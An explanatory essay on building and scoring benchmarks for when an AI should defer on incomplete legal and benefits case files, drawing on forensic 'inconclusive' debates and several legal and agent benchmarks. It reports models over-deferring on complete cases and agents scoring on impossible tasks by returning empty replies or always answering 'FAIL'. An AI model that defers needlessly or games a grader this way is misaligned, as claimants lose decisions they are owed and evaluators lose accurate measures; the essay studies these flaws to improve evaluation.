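A benchmark that gives credit for naming the missing fact also has to discourage long lists. A model that names 20 possible missing facts will often include the right one, but a benefits office can't investigate all 20. The grader could accept only the first two or three facts, or measure both the share of decisive facts that the model named and the share of its named facts that were decisive. When a case has several missing facts, one decisive fact is enough to justify deferral, but an adjudicator would want to know all of them before calling the worker.

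The same scoring rules can apply to clarifying questions if the test allows only one reply. A question about the objection counts as a deferral that identifies the missing fact, and the same question on the complete version counts as an unneeded deferral. If the test allows a conversation, the evaluator should answer the model's question and then grade its final decision. The evaluator should also count the unneeded questions, since they can waste a claimant's time even if the model always reaches the right outcome.

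Deciding which replies count as deferrals is a source of error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared two ways of counting abstentions under its original prompt. A language model that graded replies by their content counted about 20% as abstentions, but only about 13% declared an abstention in their first sentence. For one reasoning model, the two methods gave 20% and 1%. Requiring replies to end with a line that says "eligible", "ineligible" or "cannot determine", followed by any missing facts, would remove most of this ambiguity. It would also tell the model that it may defer, so a benchmark could test models with and without this line and use the results with it for the main score.

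### How forensic scientists count "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score "cannot determine" replies. Firearms examiners compare marks on cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

In 2014, Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory, a US government research center, published *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*. The study asked 218 examiners to judge whether cartridge cases had been fired by the same gun, and the researchers knew the correct answers. When the cases came from different guns, the examiners made 1,421 eliminations and 22 false identifications, and called 735 comparisons inconclusive. When the cases came from the same gun, they made 1,075 identifications and 4 false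 eliminations, and called 11 comparisons inconclusive.

The error rate depends on what happens to the inconclusive results:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as right | 22 ÷ 2,178 = 1.0% | 4 ÷ 1,090 = 0.4% |
| Excluded | 22 ÷ 1,443 = 1.5% | 4 ÷ 1,079 = 0.4% |
| Counts as wrong | 757 ÷ 2,178 = 34.8% | 15 ÷ 1,090 = 1.4% |

The same answers on comparisons of different guns give an error rate of 1% or 35%, depending on how inconclusive results are scored. An examiner who called everything inconclusive would have an error rate of 0% if those results counted as correct and 100% if they counted as errors. If they were excluded, there would be no comparisons left to calculate a rate from.

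Dror and Scurich (2020) argue in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* that an inconclusive decision is correct when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and an error when they are clear enough to support one. An identification based on marks that are too poor is also an error, even if it names the right gun. On this view, all three treatments in the table are wrong, because each gives every inconclusive decision the same score.

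Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* (2021) that calling an inconclusive decision an error is a contradiction. Either the same gun fired both cartridge cases or it didn't, and an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has asserted neither. They accept that examiners can be too cautious, but see this as a different problem from being wrong. In a 2022 paper that applied signal detection theory to the dispute, Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler also opposed counting inconclusive decisions as errors.

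Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers don't know whether each question could be answered. Baldwin and colleagues knew which gun had fired each cartridge case, but not whether the marks were clear enough for an examiner to tell, so nobody can say how many of the 735 inconclusive decisions were justified. Some may reflect local practice more than the quality of the marks, since rates of inconclusive decisions differ sharply between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

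The Colorado test, unlike the firearms study, has a known set of incomplete files, because decisive facts were removed from them on purpose. Each deferral can therefore be marked right or wrong, as Dror and Scurich recommend. Biedermann and Kotsoglou's objection has less force here, because "cannot determine" is a claim about the file that can be false.

A benchmark built from real claims would be closer to the firearms study. The agency's final decision would show how each claim ended, but not whether the original file contained enough information to decide it. Unless experts judge that separately, the safest approach is to report the deferral rate alongside the error rate on the cases the model decided, without counting any deferral as right or wrong.

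## How should inconclusive items be written and checked?

The most reliable method is to write a complete case, remove one decisive fact and keep both versions. The writer then has to check that the incomplete version is inconclusive, and that nothing except the missing fact reveals that it is.

### From a complete case to an inconclusive one

For the pay-cut case, the writer can keep three versions: one with the worker's protest (eligible), one with the signed acceptance (ineligible) and one with neither (cannot determine). The first two prove that the third is inconclusive and help explain a model's errors. If a model gets both complete versions right but answers "eligible" to the third, it can apply the rule about objections but didn't act on the missing information. If it answers "eligible" to all three, it probably doesn't know the rule or isn't using it.

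Afane and colleagues give one such pair, about a worker dismissed for using a non-prescribed controlled substance at work. Models decide the case correctly when the file covers all five statutory requirements, but standard models still decide it when the file covers only four.

The best fact to remove is one the rules require outright, such as the objection. The employer's finances would be a worse choice because they are only one of several factors in judging whether a cut was unreasonable. An adjudicator might reach the same result without them, so experts could disagree about whether the item is inconclusive.

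It is also easier to start from a case in which the worker is eligible, because the worker then meets every requirement and removing any required fact makes the outcome impossible to determine. If the worker is ineligible, they may fail two requirements, and removing the fact behind one failure would still leave them ineligible.

The writer can then vary how many facts are missing. A file with four removable facts has 15 incomplete versions: four lack one fact, six lack two, four lack three and one lacks all four. A small benchmark could use the complete file, the four versions missing one fact and the version missing all four. Testing each single omission separately would show whether models overlook some missing facts more than others.

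### When the label is wrong

Sometimes a reader can still infer the missing fact. If the pay-cut file says that the worker quit "after the manager refused to reconsider", the worker must have objected, even if the writer deleted the email.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts remove such traces from a test based on 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each judgment, a language model wrote two conversations in which a layperson consults a lawyer, one with all the facts and one without those that decided the dispute. Two experts with master's degrees in law deleted leftover clues from the incomplete versions and compared the remaining facts with the court's reasoning to confirm that they no longer supported a definite conclusion.

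However, only one expert checked each judgment, and each expert spent 12 hours on 216 judgments, or just over three minutes per judgment. That is little time to read both conversations and compare them with the court's findings, so some errors probably remain.

A second legal ground can also settle the case. If the pay-cut file shows that the worker had earned too little to qualify for benefits, the answer is "ineligible" with or without an objection. To check for this problem in GRACE, their dataset on Canadian law, Xu and colleagues use a language model that works through the statute and flags "uncertainty" questions whose facts do determine the outcome. But they check only a sample this way, and the unchecked questions stay in the dataset. They also asked a Canadian legal expert to review some questions, but the expert couldn't finish before the submission deadline.

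Complete cases can be mislabeled too. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reread questions from two datasets whose answer keys contained only "yes" or "no". They judged 9% of the questions in one dataset and 13% in the other to be unanswerable. One question asks whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage doesn't mention Australia. If 10% of a benchmark's complete cases had this problem, a perfect model would be scored as deferring unnecessarily on that 10%.

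Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) tried to prevent this in *CALRK-Bench*, a test on Korean law. They had GPT-5 answer each legal question twice, first with the statute an expert had relied on, then with the expert's answer as well. They kept only the questions where the two conclusions matched, since a match suggests that the statute alone was enough. But GPT-5 could conclude only "possible" or "impossible", so some matches could be due to chance.

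### When the model knows the missing fact

If an inconclusive item comes from a published case, a model may have learned the missing fact in training. For example, a writer could turn *Nimmo v. Town of Monument* into an inconclusive item by leaving out the supervisor's grievance, but a model trained on the court's opinion might have memorized that fact. This can't happen with the pay-cut file, because its worker is invented.

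*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in systems that retrieve documents before answering. It counts documents as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the documents after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models had mostly learned these answers in training. The other reasons they give are that a model has a 50% chance of guessing a yes/no answer correctly, that it may fill a small gap in the documents from memory, and that some of the labels are wrong.

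A correct answer from memory is useful for a trivia question, but a decision on a benefits claim needs support in the file, so the prompt should tell the model to rely only on the file and the supplied rules. A benchmark writer can also give models the question without the file. If they choose the original case's outcome more often than chance, they may have memorized the case.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a follow-up from August, includes a test without documents. It also tests models on the same questions with good, partly degraded, missing and misleading evidence. The researcher makes evidence misleading by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), another follow-up, telling models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

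*When the Knowledge Runs Out* also tests questions that the evidence only partly answers. In the pay-cut example, such a question might be "Was the cut permanent, and is the worker eligible?" The file answers the first part but not the second. A benchmark that gives the whole question one label can't show whether a model treats the two parts differently.

### Clues in the wording

The question should not suggest that anything is missing. GRACE's instructions for the model that writes the questions include a good example, "Determine whether the Minister's direction is valid and enforceable against Arthur", and a bad example that asks which critical fact is missing.

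A second model then answers the questions without knowing their type. It must first label the facts and law "sufficient" or "insufficient" and name anything missing. This step could measure how well the model recognizes gaps, but Xu and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

GRACE's "adversarial" questions are easy to recognize because they specify which party the model represents. The dataset also has no paired items, so its uncertainty questions may differ from the others in subject or style as well as in completeness.

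Paired items avoid most of these differences, but removing a sentence makes a file shorter. Suppose complete files average 120 words, with a standard deviation of 20, and each missing fact shortens a file by 15 words. With equal numbers of complete files and files missing one fact, a rule that labels the shorter ones inconclusive could be right about 65% of the time, for a J of 0.29, using only length. If four facts were missing, the same kind of rule could be right 93% of the time, for a J of 0.87.

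A writer can avoid this by replacing the missing fact with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as the name of the worker's department. Complete files need similar irrelevant details, or the filler becomes a clue. In LexPilot, both conversations in a pair have the same number of turns.

The type of question can also be a clue. The Colorado questions about the law in general are probably all complete cases, and if so, a model could learn never to defer on them.

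To find such clues, a benchmark writer can train a simple classifier on only surface features, such as the file's length and the wording of the question. If half the items are inconclusive, the classifier should be right only about half the time on new items. All versions of a scenario should go in the same set, whether training or test, or the classifier could recognize scenarios from its training.

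A higher score would show that the clues exist, but not that a particular model uses them. A model that has never seen the benchmark is unlikely to know how long a complete file usually is. Models trained on similar items are more likely to use such clues.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) shows how the choice of sources can hint at which questions are unanswerable. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions come from websites such as Quora, and its 2,337 answerable ones from three existing datasets. The researchers chose answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but a classifier might still recognize a typical Quora question.

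The best-known attempt to remove such clues is SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, observed that existing datasets either had only answerable questions or had unanswerable ones that were easy to spot. They added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a reading test, and had crowdworkers write them to look like answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored only 66% on the new one. (The score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the key.)

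This shows how much a high score can depend on every question having an answer. But the drop alone doesn't show how much came from false answers to the new questions and how much from unneeded abstentions on the old ones.

### Credit for doing nothing

Tests of AI agents can go wrong when they count inaction as success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, and compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. For impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the correct final state is an unchanged database.

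Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks, which made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Although this agent couldn't look up a ticket or read the rules, it therefore scored 38% on the airline test, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

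*WebArena* (2023), a test of agents that use websites, includes impossible tasks modeled on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. One asks for a shop's phone number that the site doesn't provide. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem here. The language model grading these tasks accepted an empty reply as correct.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, requires an explicit response to infeasible tasks. According to *AnyAct* (2026), an agent gets full credit for an infeasible task if its last action is "FAIL". Of the 198 OSWorld tasks in that paper, 21 are infeasible, so an agent that always answered "FAIL" would score about 11%. The same agent would score 38% on the tasks for the image editor GIMP, where 10 of 26 are infeasible.

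Later tests address these problems in different ways:

- *WebArena-Verified*, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses, has audited tasks and reference answers, and fixed grading programs.
- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) removes tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous after review. This prevents easy credit for giving up, but the test can no longer show whether an agent recognizes an impossible task.
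- *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) grades the agent's reasoning as well as its action, and gives no credit to an agent that carries on as if an impossible task could be done.
- *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gives credit for a feasible task only if the agent both recognizes that it is feasible and completes it. An agent that calls every task infeasible still gets credit for the infeasible ones, so the score needs to be compared with that baseline.

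An empty reply on the pay-cut file should score zero, just as "I don't know" does. *DeclineCraft* similarly does not label a response as an abstention if the model ran out of space before giving a final answer.

### Real case files and human baselines

Real files are messier than files from which someone has deleted a fact. The pay-cut file might contain a note that the worker "wasn't happy" about the new rate but not show whether the worker told anyone. A model that handles deleted facts well could still treat this note as proof that the worker objected, or believe whichever account comes first when the worker and the manager disagree.

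*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) suggests that models have trouble with conflicting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction in the documents and abstained, but many other models relied on a single source. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, separates what a client believes from what the court record shows. It finds that models may accept the client's version and present it as a professional conclusion. It warns that testing only with cooperative, well-informed clients would overestimate a model's ability.

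A benchmark can use real people's omissions to decide which facts to remove. Before building LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues had 16 students read about real cases for two minutes each, then write to a legal assistant from memory. Each case had two decisive details. Students without legal training left out at least one in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for law students. The students may have simply forgotten some of these details, which would be less common among people describing their own disputes.

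Real questions can also be unanswerable for several reasons. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that a company's privacy policy didn't answer. Of the relevant questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous, and almost all the others were reasonable questions that the policy didn't cover.

A human baseline would show whether experts agree with the answer key. Adjudicators could read the same files and instructions as the models, then say whether they can decide each case and what they would ask. Afane and colleagues report no human baseline for the Colorado questions. If adjudicators deferred on nearly all the inconclusive cases, the models' 15% would show a real gap between models and experts. If they deferred on only 60%, some labels might be wrong, or the standard prompt might discourage people as well as models from deferring.

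For *EgoIntent*, a test on videos of everyday tasks, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) had three people try 320 items and measured how often the items were answerable as well as how well people answered them. People could infer someone's immediate goal in 91.6% of the items but the next action in only 70.8%. For the next action, 32.8% of the items had more than one reasonable answer. A legal benchmark could use similar figures to find items whose labels need another review.

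### Whether to ask and what to ask

A single score can fail to separate noticing that information is missing from knowing what to ask for. CALRK-Bench, for example, withholds law instead of facts. A model reads a real legal question with some statutes and chooses one of four options. One option is that no further law is needed, and the other three name statutes that might be missing.

GPT-5 with low reasoning effort was right on 97% of questions when it had all the necessary statutes, but on only 65% when some were missing. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 33% and 76%. When a statute is missing, a model that picks the wrong one gets the same score as a model that answers "nothing needed", even though only the first detected that one was missing.

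The results are also less precise than the number of questions suggests, because all 279 questions come from just 22 consultations.

LexPilot scores the two skills separately. In the first task, the model decides whether a conversation contains enough information. In the second, it must ask questions about an incomplete conversation, and it passes if at least one question in two rounds is relevant and answerable. J is calculated from the published results for the first task.

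| Model | Incomplete cases recognized | Complete cases recognized | J | Asked a useful question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 61% | 0.45 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 61% | 0.42 | 73% |
| LegalOne-8B | 77% | 59% | 0.36 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 78% | 53% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72% | 48% | 0.20 | 68% |

LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, is better than Qwen3.8-Max at telling whether facts are missing but worse at asking about them. Even Claude Opus 5 asked for more information in 39% of the complete cases. The prompt invited questions, which may have made models more cautious, and some of the "complete" conversations may have had gaps that the experts missed.

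The questions a model asks can affect its final answer. Zhang and colleagues had models predict the court's ruling on each claim and measured agreement with the court on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 without asking anything, 0.56 after questions that recovered the missing facts and 0.39 after questions that didn't. In these prepared conversations, at least, asking questions that didn't recover the facts was slightly worse than asking nothing. With the complete conversation, the model scored 0.65.

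### What a benchmark should report

- **Both versions of each case, with the missing fact identified.** Without them, readers can't check whether another fact in the file reveals it or another ground settles the case.
- **Results by the number and type of missing facts.** A file with four gaps is easier to recognize as incomplete than one with a single gap.
- **How experts checked the labels and how often they agreed.** LexPilot's experts had about three minutes per judgment, and annotators found up to 13% of supposedly yes/no questions unanswerable.
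- **Scores without the file.** Models in the Google study answered many questions correctly from insufficient documents.
- **The accuracy of a classifier that sees only surface clues.** File length alone could produce a respectable J.
- **The scores of a system that always defers and one that returns nothing.** An empty agent beat one based on GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks.
- **Separate scores for noticing a gap and for naming the missing fact.** LegalOne-8B and Qwen3.8-Max rank differently on these two skills.
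- **Human scores on the same items, including some with vague or conflicting evidence.** Deleted facts alone don't represent real files, and the Colorado scores have no human results for comparison.
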